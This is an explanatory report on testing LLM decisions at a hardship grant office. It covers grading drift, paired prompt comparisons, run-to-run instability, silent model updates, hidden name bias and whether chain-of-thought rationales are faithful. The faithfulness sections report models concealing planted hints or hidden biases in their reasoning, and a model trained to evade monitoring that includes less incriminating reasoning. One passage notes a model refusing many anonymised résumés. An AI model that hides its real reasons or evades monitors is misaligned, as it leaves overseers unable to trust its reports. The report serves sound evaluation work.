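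Participants changed their grading criteria in two ways, and five of the nine did both. They added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't imagined, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. Others had to decide whether a model told to leave out hashtags could still list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Some went back and changed earlier grades, while another admitted to marking outputs as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades.

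All nine participants could program, and the researchers supplied their task. But drift doesn't seem to depend on writing code, and a caseworker who reads real applications will meet situations that the rule writers didn't foresee.

Drift is partly useful because it is how people discover what their rules leave out. The grant office learned that it had no instruction for cash workers only because someone read a cash worker's file. A team that set its criteria before reading any files and never revised them would keep marking refusals of cash workers as correct.

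Changing standards partway through is a problem for consistent decisions, though. Suppose a caseworker reading 200 refusals changes her mind at number 120 about what "documented" means. Two applicants with the same facts may now have different verdicts, and the office may copy both into its test set. The direction of the change also matters, because the participants who went from "all" to "most" were moving their standard towards what the model already did. That can be a sensible compromise in a product, but at the grant office it could mean that caseworkers gradually accept a misreading of the rules because they see it every day.

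The office can keep the benefit if it records each change of mind. The caseworker notes what changed and why, and someone with authority over the grant rules accepts or rejects the new reading. The caseworker then rechecks the first 119 files. This is tedious, but otherwise an applicant's result can depend on where her file was in the queue.

### One final judge or several

Practitioners disagree about how many people should set the standard. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) argues that most small and medium-sized companies should appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. This person can consult colleagues but has the final word, which avoids conflicting labels and prolonged arguments. If a company feels it needs five experts to assess one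 conversation, the article suggests that the product may be too broad in scope. It accepts that large organisations or work across different cultures may need several reviewers, and recommends measuring their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement.

Using several reviewers can reveal disagreements that a single expert's consistency would hide. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identified as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A company that appointed one person to judge toxicity would get only one of these outlooks. The auditors who worked with Lam and colleagues also disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual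 disabilities. Some objected only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed in all cases. Michelle Lam, who led the study, thinks developers should know about such differences and then choose openly which view their system will follow.

The argument for having one person judge product quality is strong. Somebody has to decide whether the emails should be long or short, and a quick decision is very valuable. Customers who dislike the result can usually go elsewhere, and the company itself bears the consequences of a poor choice.

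The cleaner can't apply to another city office, and she is the one harmed by a mistake. If the office has only one judge and that person misreads the rule on savings, the error goes into the test set and the prompt, and then into thousands of decisions, with no colleague's label to contradict it. In the cleaner's case, the two caseworkers disagreed, which showed that the office had never decided how to handle a missing statement. If only one of them had judged it, they would have given a clear answer and nobody would have noticed the question.

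For high-stakes decisions, at least two people should judge separately, and the office should read their disagreements before averaging their judgments. The second reviewer doesn't have to read every file. If the office audits 4,000 decisions a year, that person could read a random 400 and any others that the first reviewer found difficult. A majority vote is a poor way to settle disagreements, since two caseworkers who have never dealt with cash workers would outvote the one who has. One named person should still make the final decision and write down the reason, which is consistent with the advice on hamel.dev, but that person needs authority over the grant rules as well as knowledge of them.

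The choice of reviewers matters as much as the number. Three caseworkers with the same training may all read "documented" the same way, while an adviser from a tenants' group or a former applicant might read it differently. The toxicity audits suggest that such people notice faults that insiders miss.

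## How can a reviewer tell whether a new prompt version is better?

The quickest way for the grant office's reviewers to compare two prompt versions is to open two or three applications, read the old and new outputs side by side, and choose the version that looks better. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) reports interviews with five practitioners who build products on language models. Quick checks like this drove most of their daily work. One described three developers who tried about 100 queries in sessions of an hour or two and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. Another relied on "more of a gut feeling" because people at the company could review outputs properly only about once a month.

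Three outputs are too few to show which version is better, even in the simplest case. Suppose a new version corrects the old one's mistake on 9% of applications and makes a new mistake on 5%. A reviewer who opens three applications at random has nearly a two-in-three chance of seeing no difference in accuracy, and an 86% chance of missing every new mistake. Real comparisons are harder, because outputs also vary for reasons unrelated to which version is better.

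### The same prompt can give different answers

A model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable word and return the same text every time. In practice the text often varies, because suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly alters the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. With software that removed the effect of the mix, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the system handled about a third less work.

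A differently worded letter may still contain the same decision, so the grant office needs to know how often the label changes. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 questions from US appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They asked three leading models of the time which party should win, running each question 20 times per model at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis; the answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments. A reviewer who read only one answer could not have known that the next run might favour the other side.

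Those models are now old, and they were tested on questions that judges had disagreed about. Newer studies of more ordinary material often find much less variation between runs. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash assign an urgency level to 499 descriptions of emergency patients twice, and only two levels changed (0.4%). *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models", which return a choice with probabilities instead of text. Over three runs, each model kept the same answer on between 92.3% and 100% of questions.

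Verdicts that change when a model grades the same material again tend to be the borderline ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model graded the same material five times, and about 3% of its verdicts on one set changed at least once. Every change came where the model's average probability was close to fifty-fifty. Luna, a language model in the same study, graded 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on only 71.

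The office should therefore run the old version twice on the same cases before it tests a new one. With no edit to the prompt, about one label in 200 would change at the rate in *EQUITRIAGE*, and 27 in 200 would change at Luna's rate. *LLMbench* (2026) describes a tool that sends the same prompt between three and twenty times and reports how much the outputs differ. *NeMo-Inspector* (Gitman, Gitman and Bakhturina, 2025) presents another that groups repeated runs and counts how many gave the most common answer. In live work, the office could also run each application five times and send it to a caseworker whenever the runs disagree.

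Using an LLM judge to compare the versions has the same problem, because its verdict can change when it repeats the comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models by having each repeatedly choose the better of two answers to 29 tasks, with the temperature at 1. Each reversed its preference in about 14% of repeats on average. Their preferences never changed on some tasks, but on eight of the 29, each judge's reversal rate was above 20%.

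### Small changes of wording

Prompts with the same meaning can produce very different results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on this problem, including one study that found a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between equivalent formats. More recent gaps are smaller but still large enough to matter. In *Promptception* (2025), which tested models that read both images and text, simple rephrasing shifted the accuracy of commercial models by up to 15%.

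Rewording can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (2026) studies models that decide whether content breaks a policy. When the researchers reworded the policy, the false alarm rate of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 97% to 49% on one set of harmless and harmful requests. When they swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" for another model, Gemma 2 9B, its false alarm rate on one set fell from 26% to 4%, but the share of violations it missed rose from 6% to 46%. Rewording barely changed the results of a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B. All three models are small and dated, so a current commercial model may well be steadier, but the office can't assume that its own is.

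Even when an edit has a narrow purpose, the test set needs plenty of applications that the edit has nothing to do with. Version 13 of the grant office's prompt added a sentence about signed statements for people paid in cash, but it also sent three applicants with ordinary payslips to a caseworker. A test set made up of cash workers would have missed this. Testing two or three other wordings of the new rule can also show whether the improvement depends on the exact phrasing. If it disappears when "signed statement" becomes "statement signed by the applicant", the office shouldn't expect it to last.

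### When the supplier changes the model

The office's prompt can stay the same while the model behind it changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to watch for this. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (the addresses where suppliers make a model available) and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the first piece of its reply. These numbers always vary a little, but a lasting shift means something in the model or the system running it has changed.

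The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten suppliers, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four affected models that anyone can download, and none occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no supplier confirmed a particular change. Two of the suppliers they contacted declined to give details, and one of them said it made changes regularly.

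In a 2023 study recounted in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. The paper says this happened without a change of version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original study compared openly different versions. The finding is therefore better evidence of how much an update can change a model's output than of secret changes.

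Suppliers could make model changes easier to follow. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine suppliers on what they disclose after release. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently pointed to. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in the published safety tests. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer who had kept the same settings since April noticed less consistent results and had to ask Google whether it had replaced the model.

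For a fair comparison, the office should request a dated version of the model, check the traces to see which model answered, and run both prompt versions on the same day instead of reusing a score saved months earlier for the old one. If the office also wants to move to a new model, it should test that change separately. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, rates changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest kind of update, because nobody can tell which change caused a new fault.

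### A paired comparison on 200 applications

Suppose the office has 200 past applications with agreed correct answers, and runs both versions on all of them. The old version is right on 170 (85%) and the new one on 178 (89%). Since both versions decided the same applications, the office can also see where they differ:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 160 | 10 |
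| **Old version wrong** | 18 | 12 |

On 172 applications, both versions are right or both are wrong, so these don't help the reviewer tell which is better. On the other 28, the new version fixes 18 of the old version's mistakes and gets 10 decisions wrong that the old version got right.

McNemar's test asks how surprising that split would be if the two versions were equally good. In that case, each of the 28 applications would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test works out how often 28 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 10, in either direction:

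p = 2 × (probability of 18 or more heads in 28 tosses) = 0.185

Two equally good versions would produce a gap this large in almost one comparison out of five. Researchers usually want p to be below 0.05 before they rule out chance. With 28 applications in dispute, that would take a split of at least 20 to 8. The estimated range for the true improvement runs from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about nine.

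The two totals alone can't show this. If the new version had fixed eight mistakes and made no new ones, the scores would still be 170 and 178, but p would be 0.008, which is strong evidence of an improvement. A tool that displays "85%" and "89%" above two columns leaves out the most important numbers, which are how many mistakes the new version fixed and how many it introduced.

The same test applies to the earlier comparison of versions 12 and 13, in which caseworkers preferred the new label in 11 of 14 applications. The p-value is 0.057, so the team acted on fairly good evidence that fell just short of the usual standard. That may be enough for a change that is easy to make and reverse.

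With a p of 0.185, the 200 cases don't settle whether one version is better or the two are equally good. If the office tested 600 cases and the proportions stayed the same, the split would be 54 to 30 and p would be about 0.01. Rare errors need even larger samples, as a later section explains.

An office that compares many prompt versions also has to allow for some beating the old one by luck. Freyer and colleagues used McNemar's test on 273 pairs of models, with a correction that raises the standard of evidence for each pair as the number of comparisons grows.

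### Reading the ten new mistakes

The test counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes matter more to applicants than others. Before anyone releases the new version, a domain expert should read the ten applications that it got wrong and the old version got right.

*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends something similar for every update. It measures the share of cases whose outcome changes between one version and the next:

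D = probability that version t and version t + 1 give a different outcome on the same case

At the grant office, D is at least 28 out of 200, or 14%. The office wanted some outcomes to change, so a high D isn't necessarily a fault, but comparing the outcomes shows which files to read. *RADE* also warns that D misses changes in the text of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, if the only change were that a refusal letter now gave a false reason, D would be zero.

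The expert first checks the agreed answers. In some of the ten cases, the new version may be right and the test set wrong, perhaps because the office changed its rules after the original decision. Running the ten again a few times also helps, because an application the new version gets wrong in one run out of five needs a different fix from one it gets wrong every time.

The expert then looks at what kind of mistakes remain. Suppose the errors turn out like this:

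| Kind of mistake | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses someone who qualifies | 5 | 12 |
| Pays someone who doesn't qualify | 5 | 3 |
| Sends a clear case to a caseworker | 20 | 7 |
| **All mistakes** | **30** | **22** |

The new version's higher score comes mostly from sending fewer clear cases to caseworkers. That saves staff some time, but the new version also more than doubles wrongful refusals. If the test set resembles the 40,000 applications the office receives each year, the new version would wrongly refuse about 1,400 more people annually. A needless referral takes a caseworker perhaps ten minutes, whereas someone wrongly refused can lose their home. Based on these figures, the office should reject the new version, even though it is right more often.

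The evidence for the harm is also stronger than the evidence for the gain. Suppose that, of the 28 applications in dispute, the old version wrongly refused one and the new version wrongly refused eight. McNemar's test on those nine gives a p-value of 0.039. The office should decide before the comparison to count wrongful refusals separately, because anyone who divides 28 cases in enough ways will eventually find a striking pattern. It should also read mistakes of every kind. If staff complain only about needless referrals, each new version will make fewer of them and nobody will notice the wrongful refusals. Prompt revisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, discussed later, were also one-sided.

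### Overfitting to the test set

A prompt can score well on the test set and still fail on new files, just as a student who memorises last year's exam can fail this year's. Each time the team finds a mistake in the test set, it adds a sentence to the prompt to correct it. The score rises, but the sentence may work only for the file it was written to fix, a problem called overfitting. For example, version 13's success with the cleaner's application is weak evidence of how it will treat other cash workers, because the team wrote version 13 with her file in front of them.

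Overfitting can happen even if nobody writes a rule for a particular case. Suppose the team tries twenty equally good wordings, and any two of them differ on about 28 of the 200 applications. The best of the twenty would beat the average by about seven applications through luck alone. If the team had reported only the winner of twenty versions, the gain of eight in the comparison above would therefore be very little evidence of a better prompt.

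The usual remedy is to set some cases aside. The office might divide 400 agreed cases in half, use one half while writing the prompt, and run the finished version once on the other. Nobody who edits the prompt should read the second half. If the team edits the prompt to fix a disappointing result, those cases become part of the working set and the office needs new ones for the next check. Freyer and colleagues followed this rule, building their testing software on one set of exam questions and reporting results from another. *RADE* recommends testing every update on a permanent set, to catch old faults that return, and on a fresh set that reflects how cases are changing. At the grant office, a new form or redundancies at a local factory could make last year's applications a poor guide to this year's.

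The person who wrote the prompt shouldn't be its only judge, even if the tool hides which version produced each output. An author who intended "documented" to include signed statements will read an ambiguous file that way, and may never think to test cases the prompt doesn't cover. Someone else should choose the cases the office sets aside for testing, and caseworkers should agree on the correct answers before they see either version's output.

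### Developing the prompt and the test cases together

Lee and Kahng designed a system to replace quick checks with something more orderly. It works in a loop:

1. A language model reads the current prompt and invents inputs that the prompt may handle badly.
2. The user marks each response as correct or incorrect, and gives a reason for each mistake.
3. The system generates three similar inputs to see whether the reason holds for them too.
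4. It suggests a change to the prompt, which the user can accept, edit or reject.
5. It runs the new version on every case collected so far and shows the old and new responses side by side. An LLM judge gives each a first mark, which the user can overrule.

Sixteen university students with some background in AI used the full system to write rules for moderating comments, and did a similar task in a plain editor, with up to ten minutes for each. They collected about 14 test cases on average with the full system, compared with 8 in the plain editor. About half of the cases from the full system exposed a mistake by the model, compared with a quarter of those from the plain editor. The students then labelled 20 real comments that had not been used in writing the prompts. Prompts from the full system scored 0.69 on these comments and those from the plain editor scored 0.56 (p = 0.02), using F1,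 a measure that rewards a model both for finding harmful comments and for not flagging the others.

The result is encouraging because it comes from comments the students hadn't used. With the plain editor, four of the sixteen had finished with prompts that changed no decisions on those comments. But 20 comments is a small set. The plain editor also had no help from a language model, so the study can't show which part of the loop made the difference. The students supplied the correct answers themselves, which makes sense when someone is setting the rules of a new forum, but a grant office has to measure a prompt against rules that the prompt's author doesn't control. A model can invent test cases, such as a cash worker with no payslips, but they won't reproduce the badly scanned letters and half-completed forms that real applicants send.

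### What people do with comparison tools

Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Comparator*, watched six people at Google use a tool for comparing two models. The tool shows pairs of responses in a table, with scores from an LLM judge and a summary of the judge's reasons. Two participants began by reading individual examples. One sorted the table to find the cases where their own model had done worst, so they could check the judge, which isn't always right. The other hid the scores and tried to predict them before looking. Caseworkers could easily copy the second approach to see whether they agree with the judge before its score can influence them.

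Others started with faults they already knew. One searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately", which often mean that a model has declined a task, and then checked whether each refusal was reasonable. Participants kept lists of such warning signs. At the grant office, a list might include "not documented" and "no evidence of". If either phrase became much more common under the new version, the caseworkers could read those outputs first. The six participants were all engineers, researchers or data scientists, and nobody checked whether their conclusions were correct, so these habits may be useful, but the study doesn't show that they work.

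In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 developers, watched eight as they edited prompts, and surveyed 50. From this they listed 50 questions that people ask when they change a prompt. They then checked 72 research and commercial tools, including Langfuse and LangSmith, and found 16 questions that none of them supported.

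Many tools could show that two versions behaved differently, but none helped identify which part of an edit caused the difference. One developer described the process as "a lot of manual comparison and eyeballing". No tool helped judge how representative the test cases were, although 90% of those who rated that question said help with it would be very or extremely useful. No tool recorded why someone made a change, either. Only two of the developers could recover that information, one from a spreadsheet and the other from memory.

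The people in this study were developers, and the researchers judged many of the tools from their documentation, so they may have missed some features. Caseworkers would probably find these gaps harder to work around, because they can't write a script to fill them. Some of the work needs only discipline. If version 13 had added the rule on signed statements and also shortened the paragraph on savings, the office could have tested each edit separately before combining them. It could also keep a dated note with every version that records the reason for the change, the applications that led to it and the person who approved it. Otherwise, someone tidying the prompt a year later may delete the sentence about signed statements without knowing that it protects people paid in cash.

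## Does the model's stated reason show why it decided as it did?

The rationale for the cleaner's refusal correctly stated that she had not documented a recent loss of income. A caseworker who read it would know only that the stated reason matched the file, although she would probably think she knew why the model had refused. The missing payslips may have decided the matter, but the model could have produced the same two-sentence rationale if the landlord's angry tone, the spelling on the form or the applicant's surname had affected the decision.

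A rationale is plausible if it fits the facts and would convince someone who knows the rules. It is faithful if it states the factors that led to the decision. Reviewers can judge plausibility by checking the rationale against the file, but this doesn't show whether it is faithful, because a rationale can be correct in every detail even when the decision was based on something else.

If the grant office's prompt asks for the label first and the two sentences afterwards, those sentences can't influence the label, because the model has already written it. A prompt can ask for the reasoning first instead. Reasoning models are trained to write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Those steps can shape the answer, because the model continues from its own text, but they may still leave out something that affected the answer.

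### Planting a hint

The standard way to test whether a model's stated reason shows why it decided as it did comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They planted a bias in the prompt, for example by reordering multiple-choice options so that the right answer in every worked example was (A). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose (A), but never mentioned the order of the options in their reasoning. When this led them to a wrong answer, they still gave detailed arguments for it.

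Later studies mostly follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

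In 2025, Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates were also low for hints such as one telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the researchers' summary, reports that the rate on graduate-level science questions was 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1 than on an easier set.

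### Whether newer models do better

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models.

Some of the large increase since 2025 may come from differences between the studies, because DeepSeek R1 was in both and its rate went from 39% to 75%. Young's hints were more explicit, the supplier may have updated the model, and the language model that judged the reasoning used a broader definition of a mention. In a companion paper, Young (2026) judged the same answers in three ways and got overall rates that differed by about 13 percentage points. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer. In *Lie to Me*, the newer of two DeepSeek models scored 90% against R1's 75%, and the newer of two Qwen models scored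 68% against 56%. Model size made little difference in that study.

The kind of hint mattered more. When the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, the reasoning mentioned it 79% of the time. The rate fell to 54% for the professor's opinion, and to 36% when the hint was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. A grant file can easily contain something similar, such as a note that a colleague refused the same applicant in January. If Young's result carries over, the old refusal could sway the new decision and seldom appear in the reasoning.

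Reviewers who read only the final answer may also miss influences that the model mentions in its reasoning. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found that about 87% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Some of the gap may reflect short answers, since the prompts asked the model to select an answer but not to explain it. Still, a caseworker who sees only a label and two sentences is reading the final answer. Offices should store the longer reasoning if they can, although some suppliers give customers only a summary of it.

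Real case files are messier than a quiz question with a hint attached. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 downloadable models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included evidence of the user's views. These views were either summarized or left for the model to infer from raw emails or browsing history. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a call to other software. When an answer followed the user's views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to follow them, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned them.

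All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the views from raw material, and less often when the material came through other software. The drop with other software ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The grant office's bank statements and landlords' letters are raw material, and some of it arrives through searches and lookups, where these models' reasoning was least complete. Instructing the models to say how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between material that came through other software and material that didn't for seven models, but widened it for four, so an office can't rely on a sentence in the prompt to fix the problem.

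Gema and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer had followed the user's views. Given one transcript where the answer had followed them and one where it hadn't, Luna ranked the pair correctly a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy by one or two percentage points when the views were in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when they came through other software.

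Newer commercial models don't always give fuller explanations of their decisions than older ones, either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, conditions very different from processing grant applications.

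### When the reasoning is still good evidence

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint experiments, the standard test, make visible reasoning look worse than it is, and that chains of thought can be reliable when researchers evaluate them with better tools. An explanation that omits one influence may still describe the others correctly. If a caseworker refuses an application because payslips are missing but forgets to mention that a colleague had warned her about them, her explanation is incomplete but still useful.

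*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model may also leave out a hint because mentioning it wouldn't help the model reach the answer, as each statement in a chain of thought usually does. On this view, the hint nudges steps in the reasoning, which is often more than a justification added after the model has settled on an answer.

The strongest evidence in favour of visible reasoning comes from tasks that a model can't do without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model that needs to carry a running total, for instance, has to write it down correctly. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their own questions didn't require written reasoning, so a model that already leaned towards an answer could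 write almost anything before giving it.

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a written step by altering the step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which a model has written "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8", and the researchers change this to 7 apples and a total of 12. If the model continues with 12, it is using the written step. If it continues with 8 without acknowledging the change, its answer did not depend on the step. It may also notice that the altered step doesn't match the question and correct it.

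Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach a decision, that reasoning can leave out other influences. A model may need its written sums to calculate an applicant's income, yet her surname may still affect whether it judges her explanation credible. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues (2026) that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

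At the grant office, the reasoning therefore deserves more trust on some points than on others. Adding up three months of income from a bank statement takes several steps, and a caseworker can check each of them. Deciding whether hardship was "sudden" takes no calculation, so the text gives weaker evidence of what tipped the decision. Either way, the rationale makes claims that she can compare with the file. A false claim is a good reason to reopen the case, but a true one doesn't show that the model decided for that reason. (Whether rationales help people catch mistakes in practice is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

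### Changing one fact and running the case again

A reviewer who doubts a rationale can test it by rerunning the case with one fact changed and seeing whether the decision changes. This takes no programming if the inspection tool lets her edit and resend a case, as many do. She should keep the prompt version, model and settings the same, and work in a test area so that the rerun doesn't send anyone a letter.

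The caseworker can start by changing the fact given in the rationale. In the cleaner's case, she would add a signed statement from the employer and change nothing else. If the label becomes "pay", the missing document did matter. If the model still returns "refuse", something not mentioned in the rationale was enough to cause the refusal.

A caseworker can also change a fact that should make no difference, such as the applicant's name. The caseworker has to replace the name everywhere, including on the bank statements and in the landlord's letter, or the model will receive a file that seems to concern two people. A name also suggests age, class and nationality, so replacing "Emily" with "Rahma" may change more than one thing.

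### The same résumé under different names

Researchers have run this check on a large scale with job applications, using a method from studies that sent employers identical applications under different names. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that language models' interview decisions favoured women and Black candidates by up to 12 percentage points. Simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context.

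In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same résumés and on loan and university applications. They used one language model to suggest features that might affect a decision, and another to write two versions of each application that differed only in one of those features. They counted the pairs in which the decision changed and applied McNemar's test. They called a feature hidden if the reasoning in those pairs gave it as a reason no more than 30% of the time.

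In hiring, the hidden effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, smaller than those Karvonen and Marks had found. Across all three tasks, every hidden gender effect favoured women and every hidden race effect favoured the minority group. In the loan task, two of Google's Gemma models also approved 3 to 4 percentage points more applications when the applicant wrote in a formal tone, which should worry any office whose applicants fill in forms in a second language.

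A model's stated reason can be convincing but misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed two loan applications with identical finances that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion, so a caseworker who read only one of them would have found a sensible argument about debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and when the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion only 12% of the time.

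These results have some weaknesses. For about a third of the hidden effects, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The rewritten applications could also differ in more than the intended feature, and the researchers' quality check rejected 42% of the proposed features for similar reasons. But similar effects appeared in different tasks and in models from several companies, which would be surprising if they all came from accidental differences in wording.

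Even when a model mentions an applicant's background, the mention doesn't show whether the background affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it tended to dismiss them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting", which a model can write whether or not it's true. Arcuschin and colleagues counted such remarks as mentions, so Grok had few hidden effects by their definition, although they note that the underlying biases still exist.

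*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women from six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. The versions also differed in how they described the candidate, with phrases such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. The researchers then kept the descriptions identical on 300 résumés and tested four models. When the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four. When it described an experienced HR expert with fairness training, only one model showed a clear effect, of about 2%.

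This study can't show whether the rationales concealed the influence of the name, because the researchers requested each rationale separately from the salary. They found that the rationales used warmer adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, mostly because the models repeated words from the résumés. They point out that a rationale is text that the model writes on request, "not a record of how it reached its answer".

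Choosing whom to interview and estimating a salary are different tasks, so a model could favour women in one and men in the other. Other recent experiments on selection mostly resemble the earlier results. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put twelve pairs of names on 60 Japanese résumés. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the women an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but GPT-4o refused to process 42% of the résumés once a placeholder had replaced the name. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates and let them choose neither. Many models chose one anyway, and for some jobs,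 such as software engineering, some of them favoured women and Black candidates.

Most of these models are a year or more old, and none of the experiments involved hardship grants. The grant office can't tell from these results whether its own model favours some applicants, or which ones. To find out, it has to run the check on its own prompt.

### What one rerun can and cannot show

Suppose the office's model favours one group by four percentage points. Changing the applicant's name would then alter only about four or five decisions in every hundred. A caseworker who changes the name on one application has a 95% chance of seeing the same label both times, and may wrongly conclude that names don't matter.

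She can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a random change in the output to her edit. If the model refuses a borderline application in eight runs out of ten, a single rerun after a refusal has a one-in-five chance of producing a different label even if she changes nothing. Keita and colleagues found that the job recommendations for the male and female versions of a résumé shared few titles. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two answers to the same prompt overlapped no more than the male and female lists did, so the low overlap alone doesn't show bias.

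Repeating both versions helps. If the caseworker runs the application ten times under each name, she can compare the number of refusals:

| Refusals under the original name | Refusals under the other name | Chance of a gap at least this large if the name has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 | 30% |
| 10 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 | 9% |
| 10 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 | 1% |

The percentages come from Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate sets of runs, whereas McNemar's test compares paired runs. A difference of nine refusals to six could easily be luck, but ten to four probably isn't.

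Even a consistent difference may have little to do with the group a name suggests, because a new name is a change of wording, and small changes of wording can alter a model's output, as the previous section explained. The caseworker should try several names from each group. If the model refuses the application under five names from one group and approves it under five from another, she has good evidence that the names affected this decision, even if the model's stated reason doesn't mention them, and enough reason to stop the refusal and report the problem.

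She still wouldn't know how often this happens or which applicants lose out overall. Arcuschin and colleagues tested each feature on between 766 and 2,500 applications, and comparing approval rates between groups, which a later section covers, also takes many cases. If changing the name doesn't change the decision, the information it carries may still have influenced the model, because an address, a first language or a former school can convey much of the same information.

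### Highlighted words

Some tools try to show directly which words mattered. Google's free Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) has one panel for editing a prompt and another that colours its words by "salience", meaning how strongly each appears to have influenced the output. A common method measures how much the probability of the output would change if the numbers representing a word inside the model shifted slightly. At the grant office, the tool might highlight the word "documented" in the instructions or the applicant's surname in the case material.

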